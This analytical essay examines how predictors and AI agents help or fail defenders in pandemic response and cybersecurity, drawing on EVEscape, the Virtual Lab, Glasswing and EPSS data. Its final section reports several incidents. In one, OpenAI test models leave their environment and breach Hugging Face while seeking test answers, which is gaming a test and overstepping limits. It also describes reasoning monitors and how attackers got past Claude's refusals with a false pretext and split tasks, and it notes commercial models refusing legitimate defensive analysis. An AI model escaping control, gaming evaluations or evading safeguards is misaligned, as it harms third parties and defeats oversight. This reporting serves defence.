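Vaccines and antibody drugs can become less effective as a virus mutates. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, built a predictor called EVEscape to estimate which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies. It multiplies three probabilities:

*P*(escape) = *P*(virus still works) × *P*(antibodies can reach the changed part) × *P*(change disrupts their binding).

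A neural network trained on the sequences of related viruses estimates whether the mutated virus would still work. Simpler calculations based on the protein's shape and chemistry produce the other two estimates. EVEscape multiplies the three estimates, so a mutation that would cripple the virus gets a low score even if it would prevent antibodies from binding.

Thadani and colleagues trained EVEscape only on data from before 2020, then compared its predictions with the mutations that appeared during the Covid pandemic. They considered only the part of the virus that attaches to human cells, and counted a mutation as seen if it had appeared more than 100 times. By May 2023, 50% of the mutations in EVEscape's top tenth of predictions had been seen. The figure was 46% for laboratory experiments that used antibodies available 17 months into the pandemic, and 32% for experiments from seven months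 earlier.

This is good evidence that a non-agentic system can sometimes replace experiments. EVEscape did about as well as laboratory experiments without antibodies from people who had been infected or vaccinated, so its forecast could have been ready more than a year earlier. However, the test was retrospective, and Thadani and colleagues designed the system knowing how the pandemic had developed. A vaccine maker relying on EVEscape at the time would also have had little early confirmation of its predictions, because only 3% of the top ones had been seen by December 2020.

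EVEscape's advantage is clearer when *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution* counts only mutations that appeared in more than 1,000 sequences. By this stricter measure, 33% of EVEscape's top 5% of predictions came true, compared with 15% of those from early laboratory experiments.

Fresh data can matter more than a sophisticated model. In *Forecasting viral antigenic evolution from phylogenetic trees*, Specht, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a newer predictor, antiGen, on sequences collected up to January 2021. It beat EVEscape by five to eight percentage points at predicting new mutations that became common, in a comparison that controlled for how easily each mutation arises. Without that control, a simple statistical model trained on the same data did best. EVEscape was trained without pandemic data, so the comparison between it and antiGen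 mainly shows the value of a year's surveillance.

Forecasts are also much less dependable for many other viruses. *Evaluating variant effect prediction across viruses* finds that current models cannot make reliable predictions for more than half of the viruses that the World Health Organization considers pandemic threats. Better forecasts would carry a risk of misuse, because a list of mutations that help a virus evade immunity could interest an attacker as well as a vaccine maker. A predictor may therefore need access controls even though it has no goals and cannot act.

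### A team of agents that designed nanobodies

The best-known agentic counterpart is the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in *Nature* in 2025. They asked a team of language-model agents to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against recent variants of the Covid virus. One agent led the team, others acted as specialists such as an immunologist and a machine-learning expert, and a critic looked for errors.

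The agents made several real scientific choices. They decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from nothing. They also built a sequence of existing tools to do it, as *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the study, explains:

1. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, evaluated possible mutations.
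2. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each altered nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein.
3. Rosetta, a physics-based program, refined the predicted structures.
4. A formula combined the scores and ranked the candidates.

People set the problem, gave high-level feedback and carried out the laboratory work. Most of the 92 designs they tested were easy to produce, and two bound to recent variants that the original nanobodies did not. One bound to JN.1 and the other to both JN.1 and KP.3.

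Two successes in 92 is a respectable result for such a search, since one good nanobody can be enough to start developing a drug. But binding to a virus does not show that a nanobody stops infection in people or is safe to inject. The commentary's claim that the system can "autonomously generate and validate" therapeutic molecules is overstated, because the validation took place in a laboratory run by people.

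The study also provides little evidence of how much the agents improved the designs. ESM, AlphaFold-Multimer and Rosetta are not agents, and a biologist could have written a script to run them in the same order. *Nanobodies in biomedicine*, a 2026 review, names eight other design tools that researchers have applied to nanobodies, with a fairly high success rate. To measure the agents' contribution, researchers would have to test their designs alongside an equal number from a workflow built by experts. The agents most plausibly saved the time of specialists in several fields, which would matter most to a small laboratory without such specialists.

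### Which step sets the pace

Moderna's Covid vaccine gives a rough idea of how long each stage can take. The table starts when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and ends when the US authorised the vaccine for emergency use that December.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 11 January to 13 January | 2 |
| Make the first batch for trials | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
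| Check the batch and prepare the first trial | 7 February to 16 March | 38 |
| Run the early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Run the final trial and get authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |
| Total | | 342 |

If a stage takes *t* days and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the saving is

*t* × (1 − 1/*s*).

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days, or 0.6% of the total. Automated equipment that made the next two stages four times as fast would have saved another 47 days, or about 14%. Saving that time would be valuable in a pandemic that was killing thousands of people a day. But the trials took 277 days, and laboratory robots cannot make volunteers develop immunity faster or shorten the time needed to show that a vaccine protects them for months.

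Moderna's scientists could design their vaccine in two days because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses. For an unfamiliar pathogen, finding out which part a vaccine should target could take far longer, and an AI that could choose and run experiments might save months. The forecasting models are also likely to be least reliable for such a pathogen, so it would be harder to replace experiments with predictions.

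Predictors can also let people start some of the slow work before they need the results. EVE-Vax, developed by the group behind EVEscape, designs harmless versions of viral proteins that resemble those of future variants. According to Harvard Medical School, researchers can use panels of these proteins to evaluate how well a vaccine would protect against such variants. If a vaccine does badly, its makers have time to change it before such a variant spreads.

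Other parts of the chain depend mainly on how quickly organisations act. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how several organisations worked for ten months to develop the screening patch and distribute it to DNA companies. The new US screening policy came out 15 months after its deadline. Gronvall wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparation, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

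### Laboratories that an AI can operate

Some laboratories already let customers order experiments online, which robots then carry out. Connecting an AI to one of these "cloud labs" would let it choose an experiment, read the result and choose the next. The Virtual Lab's agents could not work this way. If they had, they could have used the results from the first 92 nanobodies to design another batch.

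Robots could save a lot of time. If a project needs ten rounds of experiments, and each round takes people two weeks but robots two days, using robots would shorten the project from 20 weeks to 20 days. But this speed doesn't require an agent. A predictor could rank the candidates and a fixed program could send the top 100 to the robots, which fits Bengio's view that a non-agentic system can help to design experiments. An agent would be more useful when a surprising result meant that the next experiment had to be of a different kind.

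The main objection to such laboratories is that attackers could use them too. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* warns that design models could be used to create new toxins, but a toxin does no harm until somebody makes it, and laboratory work is difficult for people without training. An automated laboratory that took instructions from an AI could supply the missing skill. It might also remove a technician who would have questioned the purpose of an experiment. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* argues more broadly for building in protections as AI and biology are combined.

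Automation could even help attackers more than defenders. In the Moderna example, trials took over 80% of the time, and robots could not have shortened them much. An attacker does not need to prove that anything is safe or get a regulator's permission, so laboratory work may be a larger share of the attacker's task.

But a cloud lab also gives defenders a place to intervene. Its operator receives every instruction before the robots carry it out, and can keep records, vet customers and refuse experiments. Acelas and colleagues suggest that cloud labs could try the same AI-assisted customer checks as DNA companies. The operator could also limit the robots to approved materials and types of experiment, so that even someone using a stolen account or a manipulated agent could do little.

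These controls have the same gap as DNA screening, because an attacker can look for a laboratory that doesn't use them. Experiments may also be harder to screen than DNA, since the same procedure can serve a vaccine project or a weapon. This is a reason to have a person review unusual requests. If a person took an hour to approve each of the ten rounds, the vaccine project would take ten hours longer, which is very little compared with the months of trials that follow.

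## What deployed security systems show

Companies can change software much faster than they can test a vaccine, but security work also involves a lot of waiting for people. Records of systems in daily use give some idea of where the waiting happens. Most of these records come from companies that sell AI or security products, so it matters who compiled them and what they could see.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

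Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let selected companies and open-source developers search for vulnerabilities with its Mythos models. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) tracks these reports on a public dashboard and in a ledger. Each ledger entry starts as a hash, a code computed from the details of the finding. People can later use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't altered those details, but not to check that the flaw is real.

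These were the totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

A row can include reports that are not in the row above, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. The totals also cover only open-source software. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, they exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

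VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, drew a much harsher conclusion from the same records. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws since then. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), the ledger lists another 4,866 flaws as reported to maintainers. The ledger also contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

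The gap between 217 and 629 comes from different definitions. The smaller number counts ledger entries with the status "fixed". The larger one counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. By the larger count, maintainers had fixed 421 flaws by September, when Garrity (2026) reviewed the ledger for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. They fixed another 208 or so in the next two months, far more than 15.

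More than half of the 5,087 reports were also at most two months old in November, since only about 2,300 had gone out by early September, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. The 629 fixes amount to 12% of all reports. If every fix belonged to one of the older reports, the rate for those would be about 27%. The rate for reports that maintainers have had time to deal with is probably between these two figures, which is still low.

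Anthropic puts its true positive rate at 94.2%, but this covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about a sixth of the total. It includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's count, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine. This suggests that the 94.2% would be a poor guide to what maintainers receive when nobody has checked the reports first, although curl is only one project, and its easy flaws may have been gone because people had already searched it thoroughly.

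In June the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to verify it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because a detailed description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But this means outsiders can check the old findings much better than the recent ones.

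### Where the time goes

Reviewing possible software flaws now takes longer than finding them. In early October, Anthropic had found just over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By 2 November, it had found nearly 9,000 more, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

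Anthropic responded by letting maintainers sign up for unreviewed reports, which reach them sooner but which they must review themselves. Its *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service for those that can keep up with verified reports. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down even before the service began. According to the Atlantic Council, the number of security reports curl received had doubled in a year, and since late October curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues.

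An agent could take over much of this reviewing. It could reproduce a crash on a copy of the program, search for earlier reports of the same bug, and throw out the duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because Anthropic had found that many of the reported flaws duplicated its own findings. Judging severity is harder because it depends on how people use the program. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

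Careful checking may also get more flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted service that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes this rate to the checking, since every report includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. However, he is describing his own service, and maintainers can handle 120 reports much more easily than 5,000.

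Writing a patch seems to take less time than the rest of the process of fixing a flaw. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases and is too low. The systems in DARPA's contest produced patches in 45 minutes on average, so most of the two weeks is probably spent on waiting, reviewing and testing.

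Google has built one agent, Big Sleep, to look for vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to write patches. In August 2025, Google announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 flaws. The agent had found and reproduced each one itself, but a person checked every report before it went out. A month earlier, Google had reported that its threat analysts saw signs that attackers were preparing to exploit an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Big Sleep located the flaw, and SQLite's developers fixed it before the attackers could use it. Google is the only source for what the attackers intended.

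CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, can run a program in a debugger, test a proposed change and correct its own mistakes. When the company announced it in October 2025, open-source projects had received 72 of its security fixes over six months, and people had reviewed every patch before submission. That count leaves out any patches the reviewers rejected, so it is difficult to say how much work the agent saved them.

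OpenAI's equivalent started as Aardvark in October 2025 and became Codex Security in March 2026. It reads changes to a project's code, tries to trigger suspected flaws in an isolated copy, and proposes patches for a person to approve. OpenAI reported at the March launch that the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million changes in 30 days and found about 800 critical and 10,500 high-severity flaws. These are the tool's findings in projects that were trying it out, and they don't show how many of the flaws were fixed.

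Flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them also own the code. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Mozilla found 271 flaws while testing a Mythos model and fixed them in a single version of Firefox. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. These figures are not a controlled comparison with Glasswing's open-source work. Anthropic and its partners chose which successes to publicise, and flaws in company code may be easier to fix. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that a company can order its staff to fix a flaw, whereas Anthropic can only ask a volunteer.

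A fix protects only the machines on which somebody installs it. The rating agency Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates that they will have to install across all their systems, The Record reports.

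Many of the delays at this stage have little to do with software. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) relays some of the NCSC's examples, such as finding money to replace an old server, scheduling a time to switch it off for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. An agent could test an update on a copy of the system and predict what would break, which might make a nervous manager agree sooner, but it can't find the money for a new server. Where interruptions matter less, as on most phones and browsers, ordinary code already installs updates automatically.

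An agent with write access to live systems would therefore mainly shorten the last stage, and only for organisations willing to let it interrupt their work. Reviewing reports and writing patches also require agents, but those agents can work on copies.

### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

An organisation that can't install every patch at once has to choose which to install first. It helps that attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published in 2026 by mid-November, and VulnCheck put the exploited share at about 1.4%.

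VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited an even lower share of the flaws it credits to Anthropic, two of 442 (0.45%). This is weak evidence for VulnCheck's interpretation that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, because Glasswing aims to get flaws fixed before attackers learn about them, and many of these flaws had been public for only a few months. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

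The most widely used tool for choosing the order is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a predictor run by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Every day it gives each flaw in the public CVE catalogue a probability that somebody will detect attempts to exploit it in the next 30 days. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* how they trained its third version:

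1. They collected facts about each flaw, such as its age, the maker of the software, the type of weakness, and whether anybody had published code to exploit it.
2. Security companies supplied records of the exploitation attempts their sensors had detected.
3. A learning algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, to predict the second from the first.

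Two measures show how good such a ranking is. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that a defender would have fixed by following it, and efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers really went on to use:

coverage = attacked flaws fixed / all attacked flaws

efficiency = attacked flaws fixed / all flaws fixed.

FIRST compared EPSS with the common practice of fixing every flaw with a high severity score. Severity scores run from 0 to 10 and describe how much damage a flaw could do, not whether anyone will exploit it. The test used about 139,000 flaws and the attacks detected in October 2023. The table scales FIRST's results to a company with 10,000 known flaws, of which attackers would exploit 276 that month.

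| Rule | Flaws to fix | Attacked flaws fixed | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 5,740 | 227 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 270 | 175 | 63% | 65% |

EPSS reduces the work by about 95%, but it misses 101 attacked flaws instead of 49. That is a very good trade-off for a company that could never fix 5,740 flaws in a month. A company with more time can lower the threshold.

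The probability covers attacks anywhere in the world, so each company still has to consider its own machines. A flaw with a 5% probability of attack may deserve attention before one with a 60% probability if the first is on a hospital's main server and the second is on a spare printer. The sensors also detect mass attacks far better than a careful intrusion into one company, and a predictor trained on their records will have the same bias.

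EPSS is probably the best example of a successful non-agentic defence in routine use. It only publishes a number, and people or update software act on it. However, it can't rank flaws that aren't in the catalogue, and most of those Anthropic has found so far aren't. Its accuracy was also measured before AI-assisted attacks became common. Published exploit code has been a useful warning because writing it took skill and time. If an attacker's agent can write an exploit an hour after a patch comes out, the warning may arrive too late. FIRST has released a newer version since the test, but retraining can only use data from attacks that have already happened.

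### How fast intruders and defenders move

The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second one. According to its 2026 threat report, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds.

These figures come from CrowdStrike, which sells fast response, and cover only intrusions it could observe. An intruder stopped on the first machine has no breakout time, so the average describes the more successful criminals. It also leaves out spies, who often have reasons to move slowly.

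Under the speed inequality, an analyst who takes 45 minutes to respond would usually be too late to stop such an intruder from reaching a second machine. He might still be in time to prevent harm that could threaten the company, such as the loss of its backups, because the 29-minute figure covers only the time taken to reach a second machine. In the 27-second case, no defence that waits for a person could have prevented the breakout.

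Defenders' times are much longer, partly because they include the time before anybody notices the attack. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 had been inside the victims' systems for a median of 11 days before discovery. Its cases mostly involve organisations that needed outside help, so it rarely sees attacks that a company's own staff stopped within hours.

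In IBM's 2025 survey of organisations that had suffered a data breach, identifying the breach took an average of 181 days and containing it took another 60. Both periods fell by a similar proportion from the 2024 report. IBM also reports that organisations using AI and automation extensively identified and contained breaches about 80 days sooner than those using none. However, IBM sells such products, and the organisations that buy a lot of them probably also have more staff and better records. The category also combines predictors, fixed scripts and agents, so readers can't tell from the 80-day difference which of these helped.

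Approval time and time to detection are different measures, so one should not be subtracted from the other. But if an intruder stays unnoticed for 11 days, the 45 minutes an analyst takes to approve a response make very little difference. An agent that can contain intruders in seconds is therefore most useful to a company that already detects them within minutes.

### How much authority defenders give to AI

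*A Survey of Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research literature and found that most defensive agents still needed human approval before acting. The survey covers published designs, so it doesn't show what companies do. Unlike companies, academics don't have customers who demand a faster response or who could be locked out by mistake.

Sound surveys of security teams are harder to find, since the companies that run them usually sell the products in question. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 45% of security leaders named automated vulnerability scanning and exploit chaining among their biggest concerns, and 40% named adaptive malware. Darktrace sells software that responds to attacks on its own. Even if the figures are accurate, security leaders who worry about fast attacks haven't necessarily authorised an AI to respond to them.

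A survey would also have to ask precisely which AI systems can act without approval. Microsoft's security software has a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines warnings from several sources and, when its confidence that an attack is under way is high enough, disables an account or cuts off a machine without human approval. The feature is close to a predictor with fixed code attached. A security manager who uses it could truthfully say that AI in his company acts alone, even if his agents need approval for everything.

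According to DIGIT, the NCSC's guidance distinguishes between systems in which people approve each action beforehand, systems in which people watch and can intervene, and systems that run without human review. For riskier uses, it recommends combining human oversight with technical limits, because instructions in a prompt aren't enough. Organisations that use agents may not follow this advice.

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders can catch up quickly by handing more over to agents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that he argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political. An attacker's agent can try an exploit and see at once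 whether it worked, and the attacker loses little if it crashes the victim's server. If a defender's agent crashes the same server, it causes the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, and somebody in the company will have to answer for it.

Chismon's argument is about the near future, and NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders can do much to realise the potential of agentic defence. But the argument helps to explain why companies hold back from using it, even where the software would be capable enough.

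### What ordinary good practice would have stopped

Attacks became more common in the autumn of 2026. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks, and in early November experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI.

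NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes attackers who use agentic frameworks built for penetration testing. Criminals combine these with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and concluded that best practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

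This is the most important evidence against the view that defenders need agents to resist attackers who have them. An agent that can try thousands of ways into a system gains nothing if all of them are closed. It can find in minutes a forgotten credential that might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the remedy is still to delete the credential. The NCSC also sells no security products, unlike most other sources on the subject.

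However, the finding covers only incidents that organisations report to the NCSC or that the NCSC detects itself. Today's frameworks are easy to notice, but a quieter attacker would be less likely to appear in its records. Attackers also go for easy victims first. If every organisation followed best practice, criminals would put more effort into attacks that it doesn't stop, and best practice might then prevent a smaller share of attacks. The claim that good practice would have prevented an attack is also a judgement that experienced staff made in hindsight, which is useful but not equivalent to a trial.

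It also leaves open why so many organisations neglect the basics, which security agencies have recommended for years. If nobody knows where the forgotten keys are, a read-only agent could search for them as thoroughly as an attacker's agent does. But if the organisation lacks money or a manager's approval for the fixes, the agent will only add to the list of unfixed problems, much as Glasswing has for some maintainers.

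A week later, the NCSC published a more urgent warning after OpenAI's models took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) tells all organisations that advances in AI models have changed their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

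The two statements are compatible, since one describes the autumn's attacks and the other describes a test of stronger models. But if exploited flaws really do take three months to patch, most organisations are far from patching within hours. Automatic updates can patch standard software on standard machines that quickly. For a hospital scanner or a factory controller, somebody has to test each update first, and an agent that runs those tests overnight on a copy of the system could save days. Exposing fewer systems requires no AI, and it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

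## Case reports of defence under attack and of defenders that misfired

The NCSC issued its urgent warning after a test on a simulated network with no defenders. AI agents had already broken into a real company in July 2026, and its staff used AI to respond. Incidents like this are harder to interpret than controlled tests, but they include conditions that tests leave out, such as alarms on a Saturday night.

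### A weekend at Hugging Face

On Saturday 11 July, an intruder got into the systems Hugging Face uses to process datasets. Over the weekend it stole passwords and access keys and spread to several clusters (groups of machines managed together). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days later, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were.

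Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent spent the first two days mostly on preparation. It took 7,677 actions on the Saturday alone, or more than five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an Italian IT company. At one minute per action, a person would need about 37 eight-hour days to read all 17,600.

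The table separates what Hugging Face used AI for from what its staff did.

| Task | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sorted security alerts and connected the ones that revealed the break-in | Responded to the alarm |
| Contain | No role described | Cut off network access |
| Investigate | Rebuilt the order of events, listed the stolen credentials, and separated real damage from decoys | Recovered some of the intruder's own logs, and set up a model to analyse the evidence |
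| Recover | No role described | Closed the flaws, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials |

OpenAI later credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with stopping the intrusion, so an agent may have helped contain it. But in its own disclosure, Hugging Face described using AI only to detect and analyse the attack.

The AI helped most clearly with the investigation. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. The intruder had scrambled much of its traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, such as passwords. Decoding the traffic revealed the rest, which an intruder could keep using if the company didn't replace them.

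The agents also had evidence that most victims never see. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the intruder's own logs from an outside machine the intruder had used as a base. An analysis agent would probably be slower and less certain without such logs.

The evidence about detection is more mixed. According to the disclosure of 16 July, a language model connected the signals that exposed the break-in. According to noze, the longer report of 27 July adds that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody treated them as urgent enough or connected them at the time. Both accounts can be true if the model connected the signals only after the intruder had spread.

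According to noze's summary, the intruder had full control of one machine by 19:53 on Saturday and administrator rights over several clusters by 22:43. An analyst who needed 45 minutes to respond could have acted in the nearly three hours between if an alarm had reached him. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, but a person still decides how to respond.

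The administrator rights came from an old mistake in the settings that gave a shared account far more power than it needed. A read-only agent, a script or a careful administrator might have found the mistake in advance. Correcting it would have closed that route even if every alarm had failed.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face's staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

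The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It says it isn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

The advice is sensible, but Hugging Face was much better placed than most victims to follow it. The company had suitable hardware and staff who work with open-weight models every day. A hospital would have to buy or rent the machines and find somebody who could set up the model. It could instead get approval, before an attack, for less restricted access to a commercial model, as OpenAI arranged for Hugging Face afterwards.

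### An intruder without a criminal

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when they left the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's systems. No person had told them to attack the company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

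The incident was therefore a failure to control AI rather than a case of misuse. It is still informative about defence, because Hugging Face's staff had to detect, contain and investigate the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The refusals would also have been the same if the intruder had been working for a criminal.

The incident is a poorer guide to how much damage a criminal would do. The only customer content the models accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. OpenAI found that they had also run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. But Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, noticed that the models had sent every destructive command to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. An extortionist would have sent the real commands, and could have done disastrous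 damage in the two days before Hugging Face cut off the intruder.

A spy, by contrast, would probably move more slowly and set off fewer alarms. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and each failure gave defenders another chance to notice the attack. It is also unclear how soon criminals will have comparable agents. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype, though OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

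### Alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI also had chances to stop the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test but said there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after another alarm, they took a compromised internal service offline and revoked credentials, but they resumed hacking tests two days later.

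OpenAI detected the problem in time and had two weeks to decide what to do, but the staff on duty made the wrong decision. Making the same decision in 20 seconds would not have helped. A better predictor might have helped by estimating how likely the agents were to reach another company's systems. A fixed rule to pause any test whose agents probe the network outside their assigned area might also have helped, though it would also interrupt some harmless tests.

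OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence for a largely non-agentic defence, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. The test would be more convincing on an incident that the monitor's developers had never studied.

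OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. This makes sense under the threshold rule for blocking, because a wrongly paused test wastes some computing time, while a missed escape can harm another company. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. That software could be a monitor with fixed code attached rather than an agent.

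### A spying campaign run through Claude

Hugging Face could observe the intruder only from inside its own network, but the company that supplies an attacker's AI can see the attacker's requests and so may notice an attack on somebody else. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded.

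The campaign first got past a non-agentic defence, the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The attackers claimed to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Their activity was so persistent that it eventually exposed them. A system that analysed many requests together could therefore detect misuse that checks on individual requests had missed.

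Over the next ten days, people at Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, using Claude extensively to analyse the data. They also banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. As in the Hugging Face case, the case report describes AI helping people to understand the attack, but not choosing which accounts to close or whom to warn.

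Outsiders can't tell how much damage faster action would have prevented, because Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign and no timetable for the individual bans. A ten-day response sounds slow against software that often made several requests a second, and the victims might have lost less data if Anthropic had banned every account on the first day. But an early ban can also alert the attackers before investigators have found their other accounts.

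The attackers relied on human approval themselves. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each break-in. Anthropic gives approximate times for two stages:

| Stage | Claude's work | Human review | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw and break in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Search and copy a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

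The last column is calculated from the others. Even at the upper end, the attackers kept a person in charge of the main decisions without losing much speed. Defenders could organise an investigation in the same way, with an agent working for hours and a person spending ten minutes reviewing the proposal to shut off a server. The attackers had an advantage, though, because they chose when to pause, while a defender may keep losing machines during those ten minutes.

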